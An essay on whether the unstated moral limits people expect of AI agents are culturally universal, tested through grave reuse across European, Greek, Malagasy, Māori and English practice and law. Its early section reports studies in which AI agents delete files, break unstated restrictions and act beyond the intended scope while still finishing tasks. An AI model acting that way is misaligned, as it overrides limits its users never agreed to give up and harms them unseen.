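# How culturally variable are the commonsense constraints we expect AI to respect? The evidence from the reuse of burial grounds

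## What is a side constraint, and why test one on graves?

In moral philosophy, a side constraint is a limit on how someone may pursue a goal. Unlike an ordinary drawback, it does not give way just because the benefit is large enough. A town council observes a side constraint if it needs land for a car park but will not dig up the churchyard, however convenient the site. People expect AI systems to observe many such limits without being told to, but it is much less clear whether the limits are the same everywhere. Burial grounds are a good test because people in every society have had to decide what may happen to a grave once the living want the ground for something else.

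### Constraints and costs

The term "side constraint" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick wanted to know how a concern for people's rights should enter into a decision. One option is to make the goal as few rights violations as possible, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights." He gave the example of a mob that is killing and burning its way through a town after a crime. Someone could calm the mob by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. If only the total number of violations matters, he should do it. The other option is to treat rights as side constraints, which limit how a goal may be pursued: among the acts that do not violate constraints C, choose the one that best serves goal G. On that view, he may not punish the innocent man, even if the mob goes on killing.

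A planner who weighs wrongs against a goal chooses the act with the highest G(a) − λv(a), where G(a) is how well an act a serves the goal, v(a) is the amount of wrong in it, and λ is the weight the planner gives each unit of wrong. A planner under a side constraint chooses the act with the highest G(a) among those where v(a) is zero. If disturbing a grave saves 3,000 pounds and the first planner counts the disturbance as a loss of 2,000 pounds, that planner digs. If the planner counts it as a loss of 10,000 pounds, the grave is left alone, but only until rising land prices push the saving above that figure. No finite λ matches the second planner's behaviour for every possible saving. An infinite λ would come close, but in a footnote Nozick set such devices aside as "gimmicky" ways of rewriting a constraint as a goal.

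Nozick said he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether a side constraint must hold whatever the stakes or may be broken to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". He did discuss a weaker kind of limit. An owner might lend out a tool on the condition that the borrower observe some restriction unless breaking it would bring a gain above a stated amount or was necessary for a stated purpose. Nozick says the thing is still a tool. By the same reasoning, a grave that managers may clear once the savings pass a fixed sum is still land for use, even if that sum is high.

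That standard is very strict, and critics doubt that Nozick justified it. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), a chapter on his book, argues that he moves illicitly from "to some extent" to "entirely", since protection can be real but partial. A looser definition works better for studying actual customs. A limit counts as a side constraint if people do not trade it off against the goal in the ordinary way, even if they allow exceptions for particular reasons or on a particular person's authority.

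Nozick's argument for side constraints fits graves badly. He derived them from the fact that people are separate individuals, each with one life to lead, so a gain to one person cannot make up for a loss to another. Someone who died 80 years ago has no life left to lead. The form of the idea still carries over to graves, as a limit on how people may pursue a goal rather than a part of the goal itself, but societies may have very different reasons for that limit. In an earlier essay, *Moral Complications and Moral Structures*, Nozick expressly declined to claim that everyone's moral views share a single structure. Whether people regard disturbing a grave as ruled out, or only as a harm to be weighed against the benefits, is an empirical question.

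### What an instruction leaves out

People who instruct an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools) state a goal and little else. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example "Delete old documents to free up space". The person who types this does not want to lose the only copy of a current project, and would think it odd to have to say so. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, has a similar case in which a user asks for a tidier desktop and the assistant deletes all the files. In both cases the deletion fits the wording of the request. The grading instructions in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) treat requests that state only the goal as common, and hold the agent responsible for working out the safety limits.

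AI agents have not been good at meeting hidden requirements. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks with such requirements, and the best model met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. That figure doesn't show how well agents handle ordinary requests today, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, and stronger models have since appeared. In a later and cleaner comparison, *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on five models the same 48 tasks with and without the restrictions stated. The agents finished about as often either way, in 77.0% of runs with the restrictions stated and 77.5% without. But they kept to the restrictions in 98.7% of runs when these were stated and 4.7% when they were not, and every finished run without stated restrictions broke at least one.

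The agents also seldom asked questions. Huang and colleagues estimate that even if someone had answered every question they asked, compliance would have reached only 9.4%. The restrictions were house rules, such as a set of credentials the agent was not to touch. A conscientious person could easily miss those too, so the numbers do not measure moral sense. They do show that agents can breach an unstated limit and still finish the job at the usual rate, so a user who looks only at the result sees nothing wrong.

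Higher stakes don't seem to make agents much more careful either. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents vague instructions for running computer systems. The agents tended to act, and barely adjusted to how much damage an action could do. On controls that many services share, the rate of actions beyond the intended scope reached 60 to 77%. Whether an agent stopped to ask depended partly on the software around it. One model asked in 31.8% of runs under its maker's own software and in 10.5% under another program.

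No one can state every limit an AI should respect, so developers rely on its judgment. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) reserves fixed "hard constraints" for a few high-stakes behaviours and leaves the rest to broad principles, on the ground that rigid rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise describes agents that fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. Developers are unlikely to write a fixed rule for cemetery planning, so an agent that takes on the job will have to work from a general sense of what people would object to.

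Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two experts check that each hidden requirement was a shared expectation rather than one author's quirk. Two experts can catch a quirk, but they are much less likely to notice an assumption that they and the author all grew up with.

### The 80-year graves

Suppose the managers of a full cemetery ask an AI agent to plan the next twenty years of burials at the lowest cost. The agent has the burial register, a map and a list of prices. A neighbouring field is for sale but expensive. The cheapest plan is grave reuse, which means burying a new body in a grave that already holds an older, unrelated burial. The agent picks out the graves last used 80 years ago. Nobody has told it whether it may open these graves. The register has no living contact for most of them, and on a spreadsheet they look much like the old documents in the deletion example.

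The agent could go ahead, refuse, or ask someone with the authority to decide. The choice is difficult because the case does not name a country. Do all societies limit disturbing the dead, so that an agent could apply the limit anywhere, or do only some, so that an agent that learned it in one place would be imposing it in another? And if burial gives an answer, does it also hold for the other moral limits that people expect AI to respect?

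### Principle, rule and decision right

Asking whether a constraint is universal raises several questions, because a constraint has more than one level. The principle is the general value, such as respect for the dead. The rule is the specific requirement, such as not reopening a grave for 75 years. The decision right is the authority to permit an exception, which might belong to a relative, a priest, a judge or the cemetery's owner.

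The residents of two towns could all sincerely believe that the dead deserve respect, yet have different rules about reusing graves. In the first town, managers may reuse a grave after 75 years unless the family objects. In the second, nobody may ever reopen a grave without a court order. Reusing a grave after 80 years is therefore routine in the first town but unlawful in the second without that order. If the second town adopted the 75-year period but still required a court order, an agent could cite the same 75-year rule in both towns and still ask the wrong person for permission. Two towns could also share the 75-year rule but not the principle behind it, if one adopted it out of respect for the dead and the other out of fear of infection.

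Decision rights differ in strength as well as in who holds them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* distinguishes property rules, which let the holder of a right refuse, from liability rules, which let others go ahead if they compensate the holder. It uses this distinction to explain a puzzling turn in Nozick's book, where he allows some boundary crossings without consent so long as the victim is duly compensated. A family protected by a property rule can stop the 80-year plan, while a family protected by a liability rule can only insist on compensation, such as a new plot and a new headstone. The dead cannot accept compensation, so any society that allows it has to choose who receives it for them.

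Each level needs different evidence to settle the matter. A universal principle would gain support if peoples with no contact between them all distinguished proper from improper treatment of a body, and accepted some burden to keep the distinction, such as leaving land idle, performing a demanding rite or waiting a long time. Peoples who reopen graves are the most informative, because if they surround the act with ceremony or feel bound to give reasons for it, they are treating it as something that needs justification. A society whose members handled old bones like rubble, without anyone being troubled, would count heavily against the principle. A universal rule is far easier to refute, since it is enough to find one society that requires what another forbids. To support universal decision rights, one would need to find that the same kind of person has the final say everywhere.

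Some of this evidence can mislead. "Respect" is a vague word, and if every treatment of a corpse counts as respectful, the claim cannot fail, so a principle worth testing has to rule something out. Families who don't object may have had no way to object. Different rules may also reflect different circumstances. Bodies decay slowly in wet clay, so a town built on it has reason to wait longer before reusing graves than a town on dry sand, whatever people in either town think of the dead. A difference in rules alone therefore does not establish descriptive relativism, the factual claim that societies differ in their basic moral values (as distinct from the claim that no values are better than others).

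We also need to distinguish a constraint from a high price. If reuse rises smoothly with the cost of land, people are treating graves as expensive. If exceptions depend on who is asking, why, and how long after the burial, but not on how much they offer, people are treating graves as something closer to what Nozick described.

### Reusing, moving, building over, desecrating

"Digging up a cemetery" can mean several different acts, and people who accept one may be appalled by another. Graves can be reused while keeping the old remains in the same grave. In the method called lift and deepen, workers take out the old remains, dig the grave deeper and rebury them beneath the new burial. Relocating remains starts with exhumation, the removal of human remains from a grave, and ends with reburial somewhere else or in an ossuary, a place where bones from many graves are kept together. Building over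 a burial ground can leave every body where it was, but mourners still lose the place.

Desecration differs because the word describes the contempt in an act, not the digging. Vandals who smash a headstone desecrate a grave without touching the body, while a family who move a grandmother's bones to lie beside her husband's disturb her remains but don't consider it desecration. Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguishes infringing a constraint, which means doing the thing it names, from violating it, which means doing that thing wrongly. Reopening a grave always infringes a constraint against disturbing the dead. Societies may disagree about which infringements are violations, and the 80-year plan is a clear example of one they may disagree about. An agent that treated all these acts alike would refuse work that a community regards as routine, or take permission to reuse a grave as permission to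 build on it.

### Why graves

People die in every society, and ground that is suitable for burial and close to the living runs short, so useful plans for burial grounds regularly conflict with limits on disturbing the dead in ordinary administration. These conflicts leave evidence in registers, leases, statutes, court judgments and the bones in ossuaries. This evidence shows what people did when respecting the dead meant giving something up, which makes it better evidence than their survey answers. The dead also cannot bargain, sue or hit back, which weakens one common explanation of restraint, that people fear the person they would wrong. They may still fear the relatives, however, and many believers may fear the ghost.

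It also makes graves an unusual test case. Killing and theft have living victims who can object, and a society might well tolerate more variety in its treatment of the dead than in its treatment of the living. If so, evidence from graves would make morality as a whole look more culturally variable than it is.

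## Where is reopening a grave normal, or even a duty?

In much of Europe, families rent graves. If nobody renews the lease, the cemetery may bury someone else there, and few local people find this remarkable. People in nearby countries find it hard to believe that any cemetery would do this. In some societies, relatives have a duty to the dead to open the grave.

### Six similar countries

The fullest comparison of European practice is *Rules, Norms and Practices* by Nordh, House and colleagues (2023). They studied eight medium-sized towns in Ireland, Scotland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. In each town they mapped every cemetery still in use, read the national and local regulations, and interviewed four to eight people, mainly cemetery managers, planners and council staff, for a total of 45. This evidence is enough to establish how the cemeteries are run, but not how the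 public feels about them. All six countries have a Christian heritage, an increasingly secular population and some form of welfare state, so a large difference between them can't easily be explained by very different religions or extreme poverty.

The six countries differ a great deal over the grave right, the right to control a grave for a fixed term or for ever. In Ireland and Scotland, the researchers found perpetuity graves, sold with a promise that nobody will ever disturb them. A fixed term was normal in the other four countries.

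| Country (towns) | Grave right at the time of the study | What happens to the remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland (Cork) | Perpetual | They stay in the grave |
| Scotland (Dundee) | Perpetual | They stay in the grave |
| Luxembourg (Luxembourg City) | 15 to 30 years | Workers move them to a communal ossuary |
| Netherlands (Leeuwarden, Maastricht) | 10 to 50 years, depending on the cemetery | No national rule; the cemetery decides |
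| Norway (Drammen) | 20 years, with extensions | Workers rebury them under the new coffin |
| Sweden (Eskilstuna, Umeå) | 25 years, with extensions | Eskilstuna: reburied under the new coffin. Umeå: left in place |

In Drammen and Eskilstuna, workers remove the headstone when the lease lapses but open the grave only if they need the space. They rebury any remains they find and place the new coffin on top, a method close to lift and deepen. Umeå, in northern Sweden, has plenty of land. Where the soil allows, its cemeteries stack up to three coffins in a grave and then start a new grave, so the remains stay there indefinitely, even after the family's right has ended and the stone has been removed. Dutch cemeteries choose their own method. Some rebury the bones deeper in the same grave, and others move them to a collective one.

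Germany also has fixed-term graves. Each federal state has its own burial law, and cemeteries set a minimum rest period, commonly between 15 and 30 years, based partly on how fast bodies decay in the local soil. Families can usually extend the term if they chose and paid for a particular plot, but usually not if they have a basic row grave. When the term ends, workers level the grave, and the cemetery may reuse it. Jewish cemeteries and war graves are permanent.

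When Nordh and colleagues asked interviewees in Cork how long grave rights lasted and whether graves were reused, the questions caused confusion, and the researchers had to explain that cemeteries in other countries reuse graves. In Luxembourg City they met an Irish migrant in her fifties, whom they call Mary, who had lived there for two decades and was still shocked every time she heard that workers empty graves when the rental period ends. Mary is only one person, but her case counts against the idea that such reactions come from ignorance and wear off with exposure.

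The Irish and Scots do reopen graves, however. Families in both countries commonly bury several relatives in one plot, digging down to the earlier coffin and placing another above it. People there object to removing the dead or giving their place to a stranger, but not to burying a husband in his wife's grave.

Custom seems to do more than national law to keep these graves permanent. Nordh and colleagues found no outright legal ban on reuse in either country. According to the law blog legalblog.ie, Irish authorities may sell burial rights for ever or for a limited period. Local rules can be stricter. Limerick City and County Council's *Cemetery Bye-Laws No.s 6-11 & 13* forbid removing human remains from a grave space under any circumstances.

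Even in Cork, some graves are not granted in perpetuity. *Temporalities of cemeteries* (House, Beebeejaun and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study of Cork and Dundee, describes "non-perpetuity graves" in Cork, which the council provides for people in need and continues to own. Cemetery staff said that people who could not buy a plot in a full inner-city cemetery had sometimes asked for a non-perpetuity grave instead. They were willing to give up permanence to be buried in the place they cared about.

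### Time has a price

Ville de Luxembourg's *Règlement concernant les cimetières* (2014) allows Luxembourg City to take back graves for reuse. A family buys a concession, a renewable right to a grave for 15 or 30 years. If the concession expires, the family has another year to request a new one. After that, the city issues a warning, by letter or by a posted notice that it announces in the press, and may then take the plot back. It may also reclaim a grave that a family has neglected for three years, if the family ignores a formal notice for three months. If nobody bought a concession, the city may take the grave back after five years.

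Under the regulations, preparation for reuse begins on the day of the funeral. Coffins buried in the earth must be made of wood or another biodegradable material, and nothing inside may slow the body's decay. When workers open an old grave, they destroy what is left of the coffin, but they must leave the bones in the ground or move them to an ossuary.

Money affects how long a grave is left undisturbed in Luxembourg, as it does in the Netherlands, where Nordh and colleagues put the price of a perpetual grave at around 10,000 euros. By the previous section's test, this looks like an ordinary trade-off, because people who pay more get more years. But they can buy only time. Luxembourg's regulations set no fee for reopening a grave for a new burial before five years have passed, or for throwing the bones away with the coffin boards. Exhuming a body for any other purpose requires either special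 authorisation, on a medical inspector's advice, or an official order. Workers may not open a coffin that is still in good condition, and visitors may not climb on the tombs. If the city observes a side constraint, it concerns how people handle the remains much more than which plot they occupy.

Scandinavian families pay much less. In Norway the municipality covers the first 20 years, and an extension in Drammen costs about 35 euros a year. In Sweden a burial tax covers the first 25 years, and a 15-year extension costs about 100 euros. When a lease lapses in either country, it is less likely to be because the family couldn't afford to renew it, although it can still lapse because nobody is left to pay.

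### Scotland changes the right but not the grave

The Scottish entry in the table is out of date. According to the Scottish Government's *Changes to Duration and Extension of Right of Burial* (2026), any right granted from 1 March 2026 lasts 25 years. The holder can apply for any number of 10-year extensions, and the burial authority should contact the holder at least three months before the right expires. Earlier rights are unaffected, but they were not perpetual everywhere in Scotland. Aberdeenshire Council's *New burial rules take effect in Aberdeenshire* (2026) gives the previous term there as 40 years.

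Scotland now resembles Sweden on paper but not in practice, because ending a grave right and reopening a grave are separate acts. Dundee City Council says in its *Burial FAQs* that if nobody renews the right to a used grave, the right will return to the council, but the council will not resell the grave, bury anyone else in it or exhume the remains. The 80-year plan from the previous section would be fairly routine in Drammen once the leases had lapsed, but in Dundee an agent would have no permission to touch the graves, even if a future register listed thousands with expired rights.

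The *Burial and Cremation (Scotland) Act 2016* sets out a procedure for reusing graves, but those sections were not yet in force in February 2026. Under them, a council could consider reusing a grave containing remains only if 100 years had passed since the last burial and either the grave was in poor repair or nobody seemed to be interested in it. The council would first have to consult archaeological advisers and the Commonwealth War Graves Commission, which cares for the graves of the war dead. An objection from either would stop the plan and rule out another attempt for ten years.

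Next the council would have to write to the holder of the grave right, who could also refuse. If the holder did not reply or could not be traced, the council would publish a notice. Any relative of the dead person, up to a first cousin, could then block the plan for ten years without giving a reason. A stranger could object too, but the council would decide whether the objection had merit. If nobody stopped the plan, the council would exhume the remains, rebury them in the same grave as soon as practicable, and put the headstone back if possible.

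Scotland would differ from Luxembourg mainly in who decides whether a grave is reused. A Luxembourg family has to renew and pay to keep a grave, whereas a Scottish relative could keep one by objecting a century after the burial, even if they had never paid anything. That veto may be what makes reuse acceptable at all in Scotland. One Dundee official told Nordh and colleagues that the council had reused graves in the early 1970s, that people disliked it, and that ground would have to become "really scarce" before it tried again.

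The other periods have changed less. Luxembourg City still grants 15 or 30 years. Nordh and colleagues list no national term for the Netherlands, but Dutch law sets a minimum. The *Toelichting Beheersverordening begraafplaatsen en het crematorium 2012*, an explanatory note to one set of local cemetery rules, records that lawmakers cut the minimum term for an exclusive right to a grave from 20 years to 10.

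### When a minority needs a different rule

Fixed terms suit people who grew up with them, but are a serious problem for Jews and Muslims who believe a grave must remain undisturbed. Each country in the comparison handles this in its own way.

Luxembourg City's regulations include an exception that allows it to grant perpetual concessions in any burial area reserved for a religion, if the religion requires them. Umeå has no such rule, but in practice it does not reuse Muslim graves. A cemetery worker told Nordh and colleagues that the graves are only 1.5 metres deep, so another coffin would not fit on top, and added, "I do not think they would appreciate it." The headstones are still removed when the term ends. Leaving the graves undisturbed is considerate, and easy while Umeå has land to spare. But without a rule, Muslim families have no guarantee that the practice will continue if the land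 runs short or a less considerate manager takes over.

Nordh and colleagues report that Dutch law lets Jewish cemeteries offer perpetual graves and that lawmakers had not extended this to other minorities, such as Muslims. But the Dutch interior ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), a letter to parliament, states that any cemetery and any family may agree on a grave right for an indefinite period, or on a fixed term that the family can renew without end. At the time, three Muslim cemeteries offered permanent rest. One was full, another was filling up, and the third had only just opened. Jewish representatives thought their supply was adequate, while Muslims reported a shortage.

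The main obstacles were land, money and organisation. Dutch law entitles a "church society" to its own cemetery or part of a municipal one, but Muslim communities normally organise themselves as foundations or associations, so there was some doubt about whether they qualified. The government said that in principle they did, and promised to make this explicit in a wider reform of burial law. The parliamentary exchange *Vragen van het lid Huizenga (D66) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Huizenga and Heerma, 2026) shows that in April 2026 the reform was still waiting for funding and had not reached the Council of State, which reviews bills before parliament receives them.

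In the Netherlands, the law allows even a perpetual grave to be cleared after long neglect or when the cemetery closes. The researchers who advised the ministry concluded that nobody could guarantee eternal rest. Still, in a survey for the ministry, a third of the respondents who wished to be buried wanted a grave for an indefinite period or for ever, although the survey did not mention the cost.

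Not every Muslim wants this. The Contactorgaan Moslims en Overheid, which represents Muslim organisations to the Dutch government, said in the same consultation that Islamic practice has no concept of a "perpetual grave right". It said that in the countries Dutch Muslims' families came from, people reuse a grave after about the third generation, usually for the same family, and sooner in very large cities. By contrast, a Muslim woman in Dundee, originally from Bangladesh, told House and colleagues that she took comfort in the council's refusal to reuse graves and hoped hers would last a thousand years. A planner could not tell which of these views a family held just from knowing that the grave was in the Muslim section.

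### Greece: bringing the dead back into the light

The cemeteries described so far reopen graves to reuse the ground, but in other places people do so chiefly for the sake of the dead. Anthropologists use the term secondary burial for customs in which people deliberately recover remains after decay and give them a second, final resting place.

Both motives are present in Greece. Loring Danforth's *The Death Rituals of Rural Greece* (1982) describes Potamia, a village in Thessaly where families exhumed their dead after about five years. Until then, the women closest to the dead person visited the grave constantly, lit its oil lamp and sang laments. The book begins with the exhumation of Eleni, a young woman who had died in a road accident. Women of the village dug while others lamented. When they reached the skull, they lifted it out, kissed it, wrapped it in a white cloth and gave it to Eleni's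 mother, who held it in her arms. They put the rest of the bones in a metal box, the priest poured wine over them, and the women carried the box to the ossuary that held the bones of the village's other dead.

The villagers also inspected the remains. Clean, pale bones were a sign that God had forgiven the dead person's sins. Dark bones or undecayed flesh suggested the opposite, and the villagers reburied such a body for a further period while the priest prayed for it. One reason villagers gave for exhumation was that it freed the dead from the weight of the earth on their chests. A Greek mourner who wants to lift her mother out of the earth may be as concerned for her mother's comfort as an English mourner who hopes that hers will rest undisturbed.

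Greeks still care who digs up the bones and what happens to them. An outsider who dug up Eleni without her family would have outraged people in Potamia. So would a family who left the bones in a heap or never came to collect them. In Athens, where burial space is short, families commonly rent a grave for only three years. The ritual is under strain there because bodies often haven't decayed completely by then, and because the bones may end up in a common pit if relatives don't pay to store them. Villagers and Athenians follow nearly the same rule, to exhume after a few years. The rule serves the dead and their mourners, and in Athens it also frees graves for others who are waiting for them.

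### Madagascar: new cloth for the ancestors

In the central highlands of Madagascar, families reopen their ancestral tombs in a ritual called famadihana, often translated as "the turning of the bones". Graeber's *Dancing With Corpses Reconsidered* studies the ritual around the town of Arivonimamo. A family holds one every three to nine years, usually in the dry season, and often asks an astrologer to choose the day.

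In Madagascar, relatives bring the bodies out of the tomb in order, the oldest ancestors first, and wrap each one in fresh silk or polyester. A band plays, and the family dance with the wrapped bodies. The newspaper report *In Madagascar, the Living Dance With the Dead* (2010) describes how they then set the bundles down, run their fingers along the bones through the cloth, and shift the bones and dust to keep a human shape. "We do not come from mud", one participant said; "we come from these bodies." Elders explain to the children who these people were.

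Lichtefeld writes on an Emory University blog that the living also tell the dead the family's news and ask for their blessing. They then return the bodies to the tomb with gifts of money and alcohol, lay them upside down to close the cycle of life and death, and seal the tomb until next time. Lichtefeld compares the ritual with ma'nene in Tana Toraja, Indonesia, where families take out their dead to clean them.

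The family follow demanding rules about who may open the tomb, in what order the bodies come out and how to put them back. On an Irish understanding of respect, almost everything they do is wrong, because they repeatedly disturb the dead, handle them and have a party. In their view, the worst thing they could do to an ancestor is to leave him in rotting cloth until nobody remembers his name, because the dead live on through their descendants' memory of them. Only the family can permit the tomb to be opened, and a stranger who opened it would be a tomb robber.

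A famadihana is also expensive. The family buys the shrouds, hires the musicians and feeds the guests, and they gain no extra land, since the same bodies go back into the same tomb. Because they spend a large part of their savings on it, their respect for the dead is easier to believe than that of a cemetery manager who saves money by opening a grave, though the manager may also be sincere. Malagasy people do not all agree about the ritual. Lichtefeld reports that it is in decline, partly because of the cost and partly because some Christian organisations oppose it.

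### Hahunga: the second farewell

Māori in New Zealand practised a form of secondary burial, the hahunga, until the nineteenth century. Details varied between tribes, and the fullest ceremonies were for people of high rank. After the first mourning, relatives put the body in a temporary place, such as a shallow grave, a cave or a tree, and left it there until the flesh had gone, which took a year or more.

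Then ritual experts, or others with the standing to do so, collected the bones, scraped them clean and often painted them with red ochre. The bones returned to the community, whose members wept over them and made speeches to them, as they had when the person died. Guests came from other groups. The hosts might hold one ceremony for several of their dead and spend months growing food for the feast. Finally, a few trusted people took the bones to a cave or another hidden place.

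The work carried two dangers. The first was tapu, a state of sacred restriction that applied strongly to the dead. Anyone who handled the bones became tapu too and could not touch food with their hands, so other people had to feed them until a further rite released them. The second was that an enemy might find a chief's bones and make them into fish hooks or flutes, which was among the gravest insults to his descendants, so very few people knew where the bones were.

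Māori regarded scraping a dead person's bones as an obligation and carving a fish hook from them as an outrage. Both acts involve working on the bones with a tool, but they differed in who did it and what they meant by it. A rule that simply forbade people to disturb remains would have banned both.

As Māori converted to Christianity during the nineteenth century, burial in a cemetery gradually replaced the hahunga. Many families now hold an unveiling a year or more after the funeral, at which they uncover the headstone and mourn again, and some Māori see this as the hahunga's successor. The body stays in the ground, however, and Māori whose ancestors had a duty to dig up their dead may now object strongly if anyone proposes it.

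## How did the permanent grave become the rule in England?

English ideas about the grave also changed in the nineteenth century, in much the same direction. Before then, parishes reused the same ground each generation, much as Drammen does today. The permanent grave is only about two hundred years old, and it began as a product companies sold to people who could afford it.

### The old churchyard

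Until the nineteenth century, the Church of England was responsible for burials and normally carried them out in the parish churchyard. Everyone who lived in the parish had a right to be buried there, as they still do, but no right to remain undisturbed. In *Respecting corpses* (2017), the cemetery researcher Julie Rugg and the philosopher Stephen Holland, both at the University of York, trace the reuse of churchyard graves back to the Anglo-Saxons. They point out that some Anglo-Saxon churchyards still take new burials, although their boundaries have hardly moved in hundreds of years. This is possible only if people keep reusing the ground.

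On their account, villagers accepted this because most of the dead were related to one another, which made the churchyard in effect one large family grave, and because the congregation elected the churchwardens who controlled it. People owed respect to the parish dead as a group more than to each individual skeleton.

The older view came up in court in 1820, when John Gilbert brought a case against two churchwardens of St Andrew's, Holborn, who had refused to let him bury his wife in an iron coffin. Iron keeps out thieves, but it also keeps the ground out of use for much longer. Arnold, one of the speakers in the case, called the inviolability of the grave "one of the dearest and most ancient rights of mankind". The judge, Lord Stowell, thought that "man" and "for ever" were incompatible terms. He said that each body would naturally mix with the earth and make room for the next, and that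 a cemetery belonged to the living and to "generations yet unborn" as well as to the dead. Stowell was nearer the truth about the history, because ordinary parishioners had never had the ancient right that Arnold described.

### A grave for sale

By then, industrial towns were growing so fast that their churchyards filled before the earlier bodies could decay. barnoldlaw's *Burial Law* (2024) reproduces a history by the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales. The history describes churchyards so short of fresh earth that coffins stood in stacks above the ground. Meanwhile, thieves dug up corpses to supply new anatomy schools. Rugg and Holland describe "a degree of moral panic" over grave-robbing by the 1810s.

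Protestants outside the Church of England also had reason to look elsewhere, because they wanted funerals without Anglican rites. England's first non-denominational cemetery, the Rosary in Norwich, opened in 1819. From the 1820s, private companies sold shares to fund cemeteries and sold family graves with a guarantee that nobody would ever disturb them. An Act of 1832 set up the General Cemetery Company, whose cemetery at Kensal Green became the first of seven commercial cemeteries in a ring around London.

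The buyer of a perpetuity grave paid a fee on top of the cost of the burial. This gave the buyer control of the grave, including who else was buried there, but not ownership of the land. People who could not or would not pay were buried with strangers in "public" graves. Many of the cemetery companies aimed first at the middle classes, so permanent graves were a luxury before they became a norm. From the middle of the century, publicly run cemeteries could also sell perpetuity graves.

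At the same time, the government was closing the old churchyards. George Walker's *Gatherings from Grave Yards* (1839) blamed vapours from graves for many deaths, and reformers blamed churchyards for a cholera epidemic. The Burial Acts of 1852 and 1853 let the Crown close burial grounds and let ratepayers vote to fund new ones. By April 1854, burials had stopped or would soon stop in more than 70 churchyards and chapel grounds in London alone. The law had no procedure for reopening a closed ground, and still has none. Londoners lost the burial grounds where reuse was customary, and the new cemeteries advertised that they would never reuse graves.

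### One Act, two readings

The Burial Act 1857, parts of which are still in force, makes it an offence to remove buried remains without a government licence. According to Rugg, the Act was meant to let cemeteries reuse graves after a set period, and the licence rule was meant only to stop somebody, such as a relative who disagreed about where a body should lie, from taking it away. Other accounts trace the Act to a Victorian belief that burial was for eternity. The usual reading of the Act did not rule out systematic reuse until the 1930s.

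If Rugg is right, the legal ban is less than a century old and came from a new interpretation of old wording. Even under the stricter interpretation, ministers could have licensed reuse, so the ban owed as much to their decisions as to the law. Rugg and Holland report that by the time they wrote, the Ministry of Justice had refused to license reuse for any unconsecrated ground in a council cemetery, while successive ministers said the question was under review.

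Rugg favours reuse, and this history relies heavily on her own earlier research, so her reading of the Act deserves some caution. There is much less doubt that churchyard reuse is an old practice. The Law Commission, which has no stake in her argument, also accepts that the Church has been free to reuse graves since time immemorial.

Cremation then removed much of the pressure to reconsider permanent graves. Its legality was uncertain until a judge ruled on it in 1884. Cremation followed just over 10% of deaths in 1947, 50% in 1967 and 82% in 2022. Most English families now choose cremation, yet many people are shocked at the idea of moving buried bones after 80 years. The two attitudes can be consistent, since families choose cremation while strangers choose to reuse a grave, but no simple rule about keeping bodies intact would explain both.

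### Lift and deepen

English gravediggers are used to reopening graves, because most graves hold more than one coffin. For a grave meant for two people, they dig down seven feet, lower the first coffin and fill the hole. When the second person dies, they dig again but stop six inches above the first coffin. At least two feet of earth must cover the upper one.

In lift and deepen, workers open a grave that is both full and old, so they should find only fragments of bone and coffin. They put the fragments in a container and rebury it at the bottom of the same grave. Rugg and Holland add that the public should not be able to watch, that every fragment should stay in the grave, and that the cemetery should tell the next family what it has done and let them choose a different plot.

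English law has separate names for two similar practices. In "lift and rebury", workers move the old remains to another part of the same burial ground. In "reclamation", they place a new coffin above the old one without disturbing the remains, but the earlier family loses control of the grave and may lose the headstone.

### A patchwork of permissions

The Law Commission's *Burial and Cremation* (2026), a summary of its final report, sets out where graves can now lawfully be reused. Church of England churchyards may reuse graves, but they need a decision from a church court if the work will affect remains or memorials. Council cemeteries in London have had the power since 2007, although the Law Commission's *Burial and Cremation Final Report Impact Assessment* (2026) notes an exception for Southwark. Four other burial grounds may reuse graves under their own Acts of Parliament: New Southgate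 (2017), Highgate (2022), Bishop's Stortford (2024) and Kensal Green (2025), which opened in the early years of the perpetuity grave.

Elsewhere in England and Wales, reuse is unlawful, although the maximum fine for unlawful exhumation is only £200. The 80-year plan could therefore be legal in one London borough and a crime in the next. A London council may reuse a grave 75 years after the last burial, once it has ended any private right to the grave and given public notice, but the councils in Southwark and Sheffield may not. The rules can also differ within a cemetery, because most council cemeteries have a consecrated section under Church law and an unconsecrated one under civil law. In the consecrated section, a London council also needs the church court's permission.

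Although London's councils have had legal permission to reuse graves for nearly two decades, they have made surprisingly little use of it, according to Ward in *Proposed Law Commission reforms to free up grave space*. Ward, a solicitor for the cemetery managers' professional institute, suspects the process is too cumbersome, since councils have to publicise their plans and try to trace the owners of old grave rights. Public feeling may also play a part.

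### A hundred years

The Law Commission published its final report on 18 March 2026. The main reason for wanting more reuse was a shortage of space. In a 2007 government survey, the median time until burial grounds would be full was 30 years for councils and 25 for churchyards. The survey is old and incomplete, and cemeteries have since fitted in more graves, but no better national figures exist.

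Under the Commission's proposals, any council or private burial ground could apply for the power to reuse graves. The operator would first draw up a plan that identified the graves, assessed the effect on history and wildlife, and explained what would happen to the headstones. It would then consult the public and send the plan and the consultation results to the government, which could refuse the application. Even with approval, the operator would have to follow a further procedure for each grave.

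| | London council cemeteries now | Law Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last burial | 75 years | 100 years |
| Condition of the remains | No specific rule | No more than a skeleton |
| Time to object | 6 months | 12 months |
| If a relative objects | No reuse for 25 years | No reuse for 25 years |
| Permitted methods | Lift and deepen | Lift and deepen, or lift and rebury |

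The Commission chose 100 years so that graves would not be reused within living memory, now that people live longer. A child who was five at a grandmother's funeral would be 80 after 75 years and might well still visit the grave, but would be 105 after 100 years. This waiting period protects people who remember the dead. The separate rule about skeletons protects the body itself, which might not yet be a skeleton after 100 years if it was buried in wet clay.

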